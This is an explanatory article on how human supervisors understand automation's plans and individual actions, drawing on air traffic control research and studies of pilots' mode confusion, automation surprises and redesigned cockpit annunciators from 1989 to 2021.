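# Human understanding of automation's overall plan and of its individual actions

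## What a supervisor of automation has to understand

Automation takes over work people used to do by hand and usually leaves them to monitor it. Airline pilots spend much of a flight monitoring an autopilot, and researchers in the UK are testing software that directs simulated air traffic while human controllers watch. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have been asking for about four decades what these supervisors need to know.

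A supervisor needs to understand both the automation's individual actions and the plan they belong to. An action is a single thing the automation does, such as a turn, a change of level or a change of setting, and action monitoring means checking actions as they occur. Actions usually belong to a plan, which consists of a goal, the ordered actions meant to reach it, and the conditions under which each action is due. Plan comprehension means knowing what a sequence of actions is for, well enough to say what should come next and what would change it. A supervisor who checks every action without error may still not know what the automation is about to do.

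### Supervisory control

Supervisory control is the engineering term for work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it act and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out much of the theory. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) divides the supervisor's job into six functions. The supervisor plans, teaches the computer by giving it commands, monitors how it carries them out, discovers when it has failed or finished, intervenes in an emergency or to reprogram it, and learns from the experience.

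Planning comes first on that list. The person does it, perhaps with a computer's help, and so already knows what the machine is meant to achieve. If the machine makes the plan instead, the person has to learn the goal separately, because the rest of the job still depends on knowing it, including recognizing when a task has failed or is finished.

How long a supervisor has to work out what an action is for depends on how much the automation may do alone. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, reproduces Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, at level six the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level seven the computer acts first and informs them afterwards. So at level five a supervisor can ask what a proposal is for before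 anything happens, while at level seven they have to work it out from an action already under way. The study adds that automation may be harder to observe when it responds to sensors and other computers as well as to its operator, although designers can program it to keep people informed.

### What an en-route controller does

En-route controllers look after aircraft as they climb, cruise and descend between airports. In the UK, each controller is responsible for a sector, a defined block of airspace, and gives the aircraft in it clearances, which are instructions such as a new heading or level. Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the two controllers agree the heading and level at which it will arrive. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) report on their observations of controllers in two UK operations rooms. They found that the profession considers it bad controlling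 to fail to deliver an aircraft as agreed. They also report that controllers put safety first and, once it is assured, aim for orderliness, which means giving few instructions, and for getting aircraft through quickly.

The separation rule sets a measurable standard for safety, requiring aircraft in en-route airspace to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that NATS, the company that provides en-route control in the UK, teaches its trainees a stricter standard. A controller should try to leave aircraft in a state where they will stay separated even if nobody issues another instruction, for example because the radio fails. Instructors at the NATS college also grade planning separately from safety and from the skill of directing aircraft,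 so the profession already treats a trainee's plan as something other than the sum of the trainee's instructions.

Air traffic controllers use tools that predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but they still decide for themselves what to do. According to Carvell and colleagues, no system in operation anywhere automates that decision. Controllers may supervise automation in the future, as pilots already do every day.

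### Actions, modes and targets in the cockpit

The main automation a pilot works with is the flight management system, the aircraft computer that holds the flight plan and chooses targets and modes to follow it. A target is the value the automation is currently steering towards, such as a heading of 270 degrees or an altitude of 10,000 feet. A mode is a setting that determines how the automation behaves, so the same input can produce different responses in different modes.

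The effect of extending the airbrakes depends on the automation's mode. A pilot may extend them when a controller asks for a faster descent. If the autopilot is in a mode that holds airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, the aircraft descends more steeply. If the flight management system is holding a computed path down to the runway, the airbrakes slow the aircraft without changing its rate of descent. Sherry, Feary and colleagues report in *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (2001) that this has confused pilots. VNAV is the part of the flight management system that manages climbs and descents. A typical version picks its altitude target from sixteen possibilities and its speed target from twenty-six, and it can change modes without any action by the pilot.

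A supervisor can know an autopilot's mode and target even when the autopilot has no plan. In heading mode, a simple autopilot ignores any route the pilot has programmed and holds the selected heading "until fuel starvation", according to *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration. A flight management system does have a plan, much of it entered by the pilot, but Sherry and colleagues found that no cockpit display stated where a target had come from or why the system had chosen a mode. Pilots had to infer this, mostly from the aircraft's path. They could therefore still have the questions that the researcher Earl Wiener heard from pilots in the 1980s: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

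### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Mica Endsley divides situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, into perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, worked out what each level involves for controllers by interviewing eight experienced controllers who were then teaching at the FAA's academy. For perception, a controller needs each aircraft's identity, position, altitude, heading and current clearance. Understanding includes knowing how far the separation between two aircraft exceeds the minimum and how long an aircraft will take to reach its assigned altitude. For projection, the controller needs future routes and future separation, including the effect of clearances not yet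 given.

A supervisor can monitor individual actions by perception alone, seeing a turn, checking that it is legal and moving on. An earlier analysis of controllers' operational errors, which Endsley and Rodgers cite, is evidence that perception is not enough. About 14 per cent of the errors involved misidentifying information on the radar display, while 47 per cent involved "inappropriate use of displayed data", which Endsley and Rodgers place at the levels of understanding and projection. Controllers more often drew the wrong conclusions from the data in front of them than misidentified it, although the split is rough because investigators assigned the categories after the event and some errors fell into both.

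Understanding an automated system's plan requires all three levels of situation awareness, and also knowledge of what the system will do next, which physics alone can't provide. An observer can use an aircraft's present heading and rate of climb to make a good projection of what will happen if nobody intervenes, but automation with a plan will intervene. Endsley and Rodgers were describing controllers who made their own decisions, and they deliberately kept situation awareness separate from decision making. Once software makes the decisions, the controller has to project its next decision as part of the situation.

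### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

Suppose aircraft A is cruising at flight level 320 (32,000 feet measured against a standard air pressure) and its pilot wants to climb to 360. Aircraft B is level at 340 on a track that crosses A's. A straight climb could take A through B's level just as their paths cross. The automation controlling the sector turns A to pass behind B and has it climb only to 330. Once the two aircraft are more than 5 nautical miles apart and diverging, the automation has A climb to 360 and then return to its route.

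Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, offer a notation that suits this well. Their proposed software agent, Mallard, represents each step of a plan as a planned action with three parts:

P = ⟨trigger, action, completion⟩

The agent issues the action only when the trigger condition is true, and it watches the completion condition to see whether the aircraft has done as instructed. A flight plan is a chain of such steps, P₁ → P₂ → … → Pₙ, in which the completion of one step serves as the trigger for the next. An airspace plan is the set of flight plans for every aircraft in the sector. Written out in roughly this way, the plan for A looks like this:

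| Action | Due when | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Turn A to pass behind B | At once | Gets the two aircraft past each other sooner |
| Climb A to 330 | A is established in the turn | Gains height but keeps A 1,000 feet below B |
| Climb A to 360 | More than 5 nautical miles apart and diverging | Takes A through B's level when sideways distance alone keeps them apart |
| Return A to its route | A is level at 360 | Ends the detour, with A now 2,000 feet above B |

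The triggers depend on where the aircraft are, not on the time, so if a headwind slows A, the second climb comes later and the plan remains valid. The word "diverging" is needed because A and B were also more than 5 miles apart at the start, when they were converging.

Someone who sees only the actions will find the climb to 330 odd, since A's pilot asked for 360. The climb is still correct, and it also passes the stricter test that NATS teaches, because if the radio failed at that point, A would stay at 330 and pass safely under B.

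Correct actions can still add up to a poor plan. If a third aircraft, C, is cruising at 360 and the detour brings A to that level just in front of it, the clearances have together created a new conflict, even though each one kept A properly clear of B. Kent and colleagues describe this weakness in agents that apply standard manoeuvres one at a time, where solving a local conflict can create a more severe one further on. Their design therefore simulates the whole sector again after each proposed change, and if it cannot solve the new conflicts within three successive changes, it backs up and tries something else. A plan can also be safe but clumsy. If B is only a couple of minutes from crossing, the automation could leave A at 320, wait, and then climb it straight to 360. A controller who values orderliness would prefer this plan because it takes one clearance instead of four, but inspecting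 the four clearances one at a time would not reveal the simpler option.

Now suppose that A reaches 360 and the automation never sends it back to its route. A continues on its assigned heading, well clear of other aircraft. A supervisor who checks the three clearances will find them all correct, and will notice the omission only if they expect a fourth. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which controllers caught an omission of this kind. An experimental agent had kept an aircraft on assigned headings when it could have been navigating for itself, and the controllers remarked that "we don't understand why it's still being vectored". The agent does not plan beyond its next clearance, so the controllers had no displayed plan to compare with its behaviour and instead compared it with what a competent controller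 would have done. Experienced observers can evidently supply the missing plan themselves, at least in familiar situations, but novices may not be able to. Pilots do something similar when they approach an assigned altitude. Sherry and colleagues note that if the rate of climb or descent does not start to decrease, pilots begin to wonder whether the system will level the aircraft.

An observer who knows the plan also knows when to look. Once A is level at 330, the pair needs little attention until the distance between them grows past 5 miles. Then it needs close attention, because A is about to climb through B's level. An observer who doesn't know the plan has to keep checking the pair or rely on luck. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists watching for rare, unexpected events and extrapolating complicated flight paths among controllers' weak points,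 and knowing what will trigger the climb reduces the need for both.

A supervisor who knows when to look may still fail to do so. Endsley and Rodgers recount a near-collision between two airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller had recognised the possible conflict but "became preoccupied with secondary tasks", and neither followed it up nor mentioned it to the controller who took over. One of the pilots avoided the other aircraft at the last minute with a manoeuvre that injured twenty-four people.

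### Checking outcomes instead

Arguably, a supervisor does not need to understand the automation's plan. The important outcomes are that aircraft stay apart and leave the sector where they should, and a person or a computer can check both without knowing why a particular aircraft turned. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulated copy of UK airspace, scores AI controllers largely on measures of this kind, including whether separation held, whether the agent worked in a fail-safe way, and whether each aircraft left at the correct level and near the correct point. Such checks take less effort than following the automation's reasoning, and they still work when the supervisor has misread the plan or the plan is wrong.

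Their weakness is mostly timing. The exit check would show that A had not returned to its route, but perhaps only as A left the sector in the wrong place. To catch this earlier, the supervisor has to predict, and predictions of distance also need interpreting. One UK controller told Procter and Rouncefield that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool pointed out "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding them out. Another thought 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on". Either way, the supervisor needs some knowledge of what each aircraft will do next to decide which warnings are real.

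Sanchez, Krumbholz and Silva, researchers at the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, raise a different objection in *Controller-Automation Interaction in NextGen*. They doubt that people should be checking distances at all. They imagine automation that predicts a conflict ten minutes ahead and proposes slowing one aircraft slightly and speeding up the other. A controller who has to confirm that the conflict exists and that the remedy works does nearly as much work as without the automation, and after months of reliable service will probably miss the rare mistake. The researchers would leave separation to the automation and have the controller judge the proposal using information the automation lacks, for example that the airport is about to change runways and one of the aircraft will need a different approach. For this, the controller needs only an outline of the reasoning behind the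 proposal.

This is a design argument, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the automation is robust and reliable. If it is, the supervisor does not have to check the distances but still has to know roughly what the speed change is meant to achieve. Otherwise, somebody has to keep checking the distances, whether or not they understand the plan.

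## Pilots surprised by automated flight, 1989 to 1995

In the 1980s airlines began to fly jets with a flight management system and a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replaced many of the dials. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported on a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew one of these jets, the Boeing 757. The crews were generally enthusiastic, but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

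In 1986 and 1987 Wiener asked volunteer 757 pilots how far they agreed with a series of statements. About 55 per cent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. Later accounts differ on how many agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), which reproduces Wiener's charts, gives about 20 per cent. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) gives about 30 per cent of almost 300 pilots. Even on the higher figure, about a quarter of the pilots reported surprises without agreeing that there were modes and features they did not understand.

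Wiener's pilots asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods added a question about the past, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" Woods and Sarter's later review of their research, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), added complaints, including "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

### What the surprises were

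Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then both at Ohio State University, put Wiener's two statements to pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. They also asked for descriptions of actual incidents, because a rating does not show what surprised the pilot. They sent out 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies. Of those who replied, 67 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Feary and colleagues describe this as a survey of Airbus A320 pilots and give the second figure as 40 per cent, but the original report specifies the 737-300 and 45 per cent.

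Pilots who had flown a glass cockpit before had less trouble. Of the 104 who had not, 72 per cent still met surprises and 54 per cent had gaps in their understanding, compared with 42 and 11 per cent of the 19 who had. That second group is small, and the overall response rate was only 15 per cent. Pilots with experiences to report may have been more likely to reply, so their accounts are more useful than the percentages, which are a poor guide to pilots in general.

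Some of the reports had little to do with understanding the flight. In 54, the computer rejected what the pilot typed, mostly because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. Problems with climbs and descents under VNAV formed the largest group. In 25 reports, pilots could not picture the path VNAV had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did to follow it. Another 28 described mode changes the pilot had not commanded, and 10 described losing track of the target the aircraft was flying towards.

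In one incident, an aircraft reached the point where its crew had programmed a descent to begin, with VNAV, the autopilot and the autothrottle (which sets engine thrust) all engaged. It stayed level while its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The crew eventually worked out that they had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer when a controller told them to level off at flight level 290 instead of 310. When they did start down, the system descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

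Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews in fifteen training sessions for the 737-300. The pilots soon learned the standard operations, and after the first few sessions most of their errors and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle did in a normal takeoff but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not use when needed.

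In 1998 Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated part of Wiener's questionnaire with 562 pilots of the Boeing 757 and 767 at another airline (*Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*). These pilots had more than twice as much experience of the aircraft as Wiener's, but their answers were very similar, though somewhat more positive about automation. Pilots who said they always knew the autopilot's mode were less likely to say they still encountered surprises, and this was the strongest negative correlation in the survey. Knowing the mode may well prevent surprises, but confident pilots might also be more inclined to say that they always know the mode and are never surprised.

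*Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999), a study of pilots moving to the 757 in the mid-1990s, likewise found more positive attitudes than earlier field studies had. Wiener, Chute and Moses attributed this partly to the automation having proved itself to sceptical pilots.

It is also somewhat unclear what such surveys measure. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* describes interviews with pilots who were about to train on the A320. Those who had never flown an automated aircraft voiced the same sorts of concern as those who had, so pilots may answer partly from beliefs that circulate in the profession and not only from their own experience. This makes it more important to observe what pilots can do when they use automation in demanding situations.

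### Twenty pilots fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco

Sarter and Woods designed an experiment around the trouble spots they had found in the survey and the training sessions. Twenty airline pilots each flew a 60-minute flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer, which had the relevant cockpit instruments but did not move. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training on the 737-300. An instructor sat in the second seat and played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer sat behind them, took notes and introduced failures.

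The simulated flight included routine tasks such as changing the route, building a holding pattern and setting up an instrument approach. The researchers placed tests of the pilots' knowledge among these tasks. They switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway, and watched whether the pilot noticed. They also asked what would happen if the pilot demanded too steep a climb, and which mode indications would appear next. They asked these questions during quiet parts of the flight to avoid stopping the simulation.

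| What the pilots had to do | How the 20 pilots did |
|---|---|
| Change the route, build a holding pattern, enter altitude restrictions, set up an approach | Fewer than 6 had any difficulty |
| Describe how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 disconnected the autothrottle without prompting |
| Predict the two main autothrottle indications during takeoff | 5 predicted both, 12 only one, 3 neither |
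| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Name the three ways to leave approach mode once it has captured the path to the runway | 3 named all three, 7 knew of none |
| Explain how VNAV holds speed in its two kinds of descent | 9 could for one kind, 8 for the other |

An aborted takeoff shows why pilots need to know how the autothrottle works. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers towards takeoff power. After that it stops moving them, and the pilot can move them by hand. Sixteen pilots said that to abort at 40 knots they would pull the levers back, apply reverse thrust and brake. None of them mentioned disconnecting the autothrottle, which would push the levers forward again if left on. Three realised what they had left out when the researchers asked about it directly. Of the four pilots who did disconnect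 it, one thought this was standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

Two pilots said they would hold the levers back by hand, "just in case". That would work, and a real crew might do the same without thinking about modes at all. Sarter and Woods doubted that a crew would, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. The pilots only described what they would do, so the experiment cannot show whether a real crew would hold the levers.

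The glideslope failure did not depend on what pilots said they would do. The cockpit showed the failure by removing the glideslope indications from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice although they were looking straight at it. Fifty-four per cent could say what the loss would do at the altitude where it happened, and 15 per cent could say what it would do below 1,500 feet. (These percentages do not fit a group of 20, so some pilots presumably did not answer.)

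Most pilots therefore operated the system well but did badly at predicting or explaining its behaviour. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the operating tasks were everyday ones and many of the prediction and explanation questions concerned rare events. The best evidence that rarity is not the whole explanation comes from the takeoff indications. Only a quarter of the pilots could predict both, although they appear on every takeoff with the autothrottle engaged. But a pilot may recognise an indication when it appears without being able to recall it beforehand.

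Sarter and Woods found that experience made a major difference on only three tasks. One was the question about too steep a climb, which nine of the fourteen experienced pilots and none of the six trainees answered correctly. With so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

Some pilots were surprised by their own mistakes. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods thought pilots might overestimate their understanding because they rely on a few familiar methods and seldom meet the situations that would expose the gaps. If so, questionnaires like Wiener's understate the problem.

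The experiment is good evidence that these pilots understood the system poorly. Its failure rates are a weak guide to how often pilots get into difficulty on ordinary flights, because the researchers chose situations they already knew to be troublesome. The experiment also did not test whether showing pilots the automation's plan would have helped, because the researchers did not compare pilots who were given a display or explanation of the plan with pilots who were not.

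### How a mode changes without a command

An autopilot can change mode because the pilot selects a new one, because the aircraft reaches a target, or because the system is protecting the aircraft from an unsafe condition. The 737-300 pilots most often reported protective changes. For example, if a pilot selects a rate of climb that is too steep for the available thrust, the aircraft loses speed. Once the speed leaves its permitted range, the system drops the selected rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed. The rate of climb may then change dramatically without further input from the pilot.

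A mode change may have no visible effect until the pilot's next action. Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center described a case of this kind in 1995, which Feary and colleagues retell. It involves altitude capture, the function that levels the aircraft off at a selected altitude, and the pitch mode, which governs how the autopilot raises or lowers the nose. The steps are roughly as follows:

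1. The pilot selects an altitude and the system arms altitude capture, so that it is ready to level off there.
2. During the climb the pilot changes the pitch mode. Capture stays armed, and the aircraft will still level off as planned. The pilot can do this as often as necessary.
3. The system switches into another mode without a command.
4. The pilot changes the pitch mode again, just as before. This time the aircraft does not level off at the selected altitude, but continues towards the one programmed into the flight management computer.

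The pilot takes the same action in step 4 as in step 2, where it was harmless. To predict its new effect, the pilot has to notice the silent change in step 3 and know what follows from it. Researchers later used model checking, an automatic search through the states a system can reach, to look for traps like this in a design.

Sarter and Woods describe a similar trap in their account of the A320 crash at Bangalore in 1990. When the aircraft came within 200 feet of its selected altitude, the autopilot began to capture that altitude. In that phase, selecting a lower altitude was enough to start a mode called open descent, whereas in other phases the pilot also had to pull a knob. Open descent reduces the engines to idle, holds speed by lowering the nose, and ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too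 late to recover. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was that close to the selected altitude, and so did not expect the mode to change.

Psychologists already used the term mode error for an action that suits one mode of a device but is taken while the device is in another. They had mostly studied it in word processors and other simple devices, which do nothing until the user acts. An autopilot can run for a long time without input, so a pilot can also make a mistake by failing to step in. Sarter and Woods therefore wrote about mode awareness, which they defined as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of automated systems. This takes more than reading the names of the active autopilot modes from the flight mode annunciator, a strip on the main display.

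An automation surprise happens when the automation works as designed but not as its operator expected. Woods and Sarter found that the risk is greatest when the system acts without having just been instructed to, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and will do. They also found that crews generally discover the problem from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the automation's displays. For example, the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then, there may be little time to correct it.

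Woods and Sarter describe the surprises as failures of coordination between people and machines, not of either alone. They accept that pilots' skill usually keeps these failures from doing harm. They report that some designers answered such findings by blaming erratic human behaviour and pointing out that the equipment had "performed as designed". Nothing had broken, but individual carelessness does not convincingly explain why sixteen of twenty trained pilots left out the same step.

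### Incident reports and the Strasbourg accident

Pilots in the United States can report incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Vakil and colleagues searched reports from 1990 to 1994 and found 184 in which an automation surprise involved the crew's understanding of modes. Feary and colleagues summarise how they classified them:

| What the report described | Share of the 184 reports |
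|---|---|
| Mistakes in entering the flight plan | 46% |
| A failure, such as faulty hardware or a discrepancy in the database | 34% |
| A mode change that the crew did not detect or anticipate | 20% |
| Insufficient knowledge of the system | 18% |
| Poor coordination between crew members | 14% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because about 30 per cent of the reports fell into more than one category. A third of the reports involved a failure, so some were not automation surprises on a strict definition. Only a fifth involved a missed mode change. In the most common problem, the crew entered a flight plan other than the one they intended, and the computer followed it. The figures don't measure how common these problems were, because they count only incidents that someone chose to report, and nobody knows how many went unreported.

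Confusion between modes may also have caused a fatal accident. On 20 January 1992, an A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into high ground, killing most of the people on board. The planned approach was roughly a steady descent at 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute at a typical approach speed. The aircraft was descending at an estimated 3,300 feet per minute.

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, explain how a crew could have made such a mistake. A320 pilots used the same knob to select either a descent angle or a vertical speed, and a push-button switched between them. Both values appeared in the same window as two digits, so −33 could mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute. A small label beside the number showed which applied, and the main display also showed the mode.

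Johnson and Pritchett treat the wrong mode as a speculative cause of the Strasbourg crash. They mention two other possible contributors. The captain probably had a head-up display, a glass screen in front of the windscreen that did not show autopilot modes, and the aircraft had no ground warning system. The same confusion had certainly occurred on other flights. Pilots approaching Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990 intended a three-degree descent but selected a vertical speed instead. At Gatwick a ground warning alerted the crew, and at San Diego the crew noticed after about ten seconds.

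Johnson and Pritchett ran a simulator test with 12 airline pilots to find out whether they would detect the mistake. They told the pilots the study was about landing in poor visibility and asked them to choose a descent angle and watch for the runway. On the fourth approach, an experimenter playing the second pilot deliberately set a vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.2 degrees.

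One pilot noticed the problem at once and recognised the wrong mode. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six more took control only at about 500 feet above the ground, too late to avoid hitting it, and the other four had not acted when the simulated aircraft crashed. None of the 12 had flown an A320 or used a head-up display before, and they had little reason to suspect that the other pilot had entered the wrong setting. Crews familiar with the aircraft might have done better. The test shows that competent pilots can miss the confusion, but it does not show that this happened at Strasbourg.

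In 1994 an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its pilot tried to overcome the autopilot by force. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported that this accident finally prompted the US Federal Aviation Administration to examine how crews work with automated cockpits. Its review found considerable evidence that pilots often poorly understood what the automation did. Kathy Abbott of NASA, who co-chaired the review team, said most pilots reported learning to handle these systems mainly on the job.

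### Not knowing the mode and not knowing the purpose

The pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's test knew what the descent was for, because they had chosen the angle themselves, but they did not know which mode they were in. Knowing the purpose was enough to tell them that something was wrong. All 12 were confused and concerned as the descent steepened, but only one could identify the cause. Some asked for airbrakes or a slightly shallower angle, which would have made sense in the mode they thought they were in.

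The 737-300 crew whose descent did not begin had the opposite problem. They had engaged the right modes and knew where they wanted the aircraft to go, but they misunderstood what would trigger the next action in the plan. The system would start the descent only if the cruise altitude in the computer matched the one they were flying. Eight of the 20 pilots in the simulator experiment made a similar mistake when they engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and they were surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

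Pilots can also have a plan that the automation is not set to carry out. Eleven times in the experiment, a pilot entered new targets but did not engage a mode that would fly to them. Trainees accounted for nine of these. Sarter and Woods compare this with talking to a colleague, who would understand from the new altitude alone that the pilot wanted to fly there.

Sarter and Woods attribute most such difficulties to poor mode awareness or to gaps in pilots' understanding of the system. They define mode awareness broadly, so that a pilot can lack it by failing to anticipate the system's next action as well as by failing to notice the current mode. The difference matters to designers because a more prominent mode label might have helped the pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's test, but it would have done little for the crew waiting to descend, who needed to know which condition the system was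 waiting for. Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* lists possible remedies, including displays that make errors evident and systems driven by the pilot's intent. Feary and colleagues later tested a redesigned annunciator.

When the situation became too complicated or time was short, pilots made the automation easier to follow. They stopped programming the flight management computer and set a heading, speed or altitude directly, using the knobs on the panel below the windscreen. The panel's simpler modes usually capture one target and hold it until the pilot selects another, so the pilot does not have to anticipate a longer sequence of automated actions. For one low-altitude task in the simulator experiment, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots chose the panel, while five of the six trainees chose the computer. At high altitude, where they had more time, most of the experienced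 pilots went back to the computer, partly because switching between the two made it harder to keep track of modes and targets.

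## Displays that state what the autopilot is trying to do, 1996 to 2021

Pilots who reverted to the autopilot's simpler modes gave up much of what the flight management system could do. In the 1990s, several research groups tried instead to make the full system easier to follow by changing what the cockpit displays showed. The best-documented attempt was on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, a three-engined long-haul jet. The researchers came from NASA, two universities, Boeing, the avionics company Honeywell, and Federal Express, whose pilots flew the MD-11.

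### The function the MD-11 cockpit did not show

Feary and colleagues divide flying an airliner into separate tasks. Flight planning sets the route, altitudes and speeds, and navigation determines the aircraft's position. Guidance compares that position with the current leg of the flight plan and selects targets and control modes accordingly. Control then adjusts the nose, wings and engines to reach those targets.

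Pilots of older airliners such as the DC-10 and the Boeing 727 handled guidance themselves, so the cockpit had no automated guidance to display. Designers of glass cockpits later automated guidance but modelled the flight mode annunciator on the older displays. An MD-11 pilot could therefore read the system's modes and targets but had to infer their purpose.

The MD-11's software used 289 rules to choose modes and targets for climbs and descents. Feary and colleagues reported that pilots received little or no training in this logic. They suspected this was why the system's choices surprised pilots.

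They surveyed Federal Express's MD-11 pilots, and 203 of them (37 per cent) replied. More than three-quarters of the respondents had not flown a glass cockpit before the MD-11. At least occasionally, 78 per cent had seen the aircraft slow down too early, 58 per cent had seen unexplained altitude errors, and 47 per cent had found the speed targets in a descent unpredictable. (The paper's main text gives 64 per cent for slowing down too early, but the full table supports 78.) Fewer than a quarter thought their training adequately covered how the system managed climbs and descents. One pilot was still wary of the system because "there are booby traps out to get you when you let your guard down".

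The pilots did use the system, which is called PROF on the MD-11 and VNAV on other aircraft. In descents, 20 per cent always used it and another 71 per cent usually did. Sherry and colleagues later quoted only the 20 per cent, which makes the pilots look more reluctant than they were. But Federal Express told its pilots to stay in PROF for as long as possible, so their heavy use does not show that they were comfortable with it.

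### One label for two descents

Feary and colleagues compare two situations in which the aircraft is not on the descent path that VNAV has calculated as the most efficient.

In the first case, a controller keeps the aircraft at its cruising level after it should have started down, so it is now above the path. When the controller clears it to descend, the system tries to get back to the path as quickly as it can. It sets the engines to idle and lowers the nose to speed up to about 10 knots below the aircraft's maximum.

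In the second case, the computer has calculated a path that turns out to be too steep. The system again sets the engines to idle and controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, but it holds the speed planned for the descent. The path becomes shallower lower down, so the aircraft can meet it there while holding that speed.

| | Late descent | Path descent overspeed |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The aircraft started down too late | The calculated path was too steep |
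| What the system is trying to do | Return to the path quickly | Hold its speed until the path meets the aircraft |
| Speed target in the example | 355 knots | 340 knots |
| Modes on the existing annunciator | PITCH and IDLE | PITCH and IDLE |
| Name on the new annunciator | LATE DESCENT | DESCENT OVERSPEED |

PITCH means that the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and IDLE means that the engines are at idle. Both labels are accurate in either case. The only difference on the existing annunciator is the speed target, and a pilot has to know the autopilot's logic to understand what an extra 15 knots implies.

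The distinction matters because an aircraft in a late descent is more likely to cross the next waypoint above its altitude limit, so the pilot may need to act. A pilot who does not know that the system is returning quickly to the path may also be startled by the speed. Checking the modes one at a time would not help, because the system uses the same two modes for different purposes.

Sherry and colleagues found in 2001 that the problem went beyond these two descents. They analysed a NASA research version of VNAV, representative of those in modern airliners. The combination of PITCH and IDLE THRUST could stand for any of four behaviours, including a routine step down to a lower cruising level. Pressing the VNAV button during a descent could start any of six behaviours. Several Boeing pilots pointed out that nothing marked the button as different from those next to it, which each did only one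 thing.

Sherry and colleagues proposed two design rules: each button should produce one behaviour, and each behaviour should have its own display. The second rule would remove the ambiguity in the MD-11 example, although a pilot would still have to know what the new label meant.

### An annunciator that names the behaviour

The annunciator that Feary and colleagues tested already followed the second rule. It replaced the two control modes with a single name for what the aircraft was doing. The eight names for normal operations were climb, cruise, descent, early descent, late descent, descent overspeed, and two for levelling off partway through a climb or a descent. The speed and altitude targets stayed on the display.

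The names were also meant to help pilots predict the next phase. A flight normally goes from climb to cruise to descent, so a pilot who knows the current phase can often guess the one that follows. This gives the pilot only a limited understanding of the plan, because a pilot can know that descent follows cruise without knowing what will start the descent. The 737-300 crew waiting at the top of their descent had lacked that information.

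Lance Sherry of Honeywell led a fuller design that would have shown more of the plan. It included the reason for each target, for example that the altitude came from a controller's clearance or that the speed was the normal descent speed plus 20 knots. It also had spaces for the next behaviour and the next targets. The version in the experiment left all of this out, so pilots could read what the system was doing but still had to work out what it would do next.

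### Twenty-seven pilots fly from Portland to Seattle

Feary and colleagues recruited 27 MD-11 pilots with at least a year on the aircraft and randomly assigned nine to each of three groups. The baseline group flew with the existing annunciator and no extra training. The training group used the same annunciator but had spent one and a half to two hours the night before on a computer tutorial about the logic of climbs and descents. The display group took the tutorial with pictures of the new annunciator, then flew with the new annunciator.

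Each pilot flew from Portland, Oregon, to Seattle in an MD-11 simulator without motion or an outside view. An experimenter acted as the second pilot and the air traffic controller. The pilots had to keep the aircraft in PROF for as long as possible, and the experimenters stopped the simulation eight times to ask questions.

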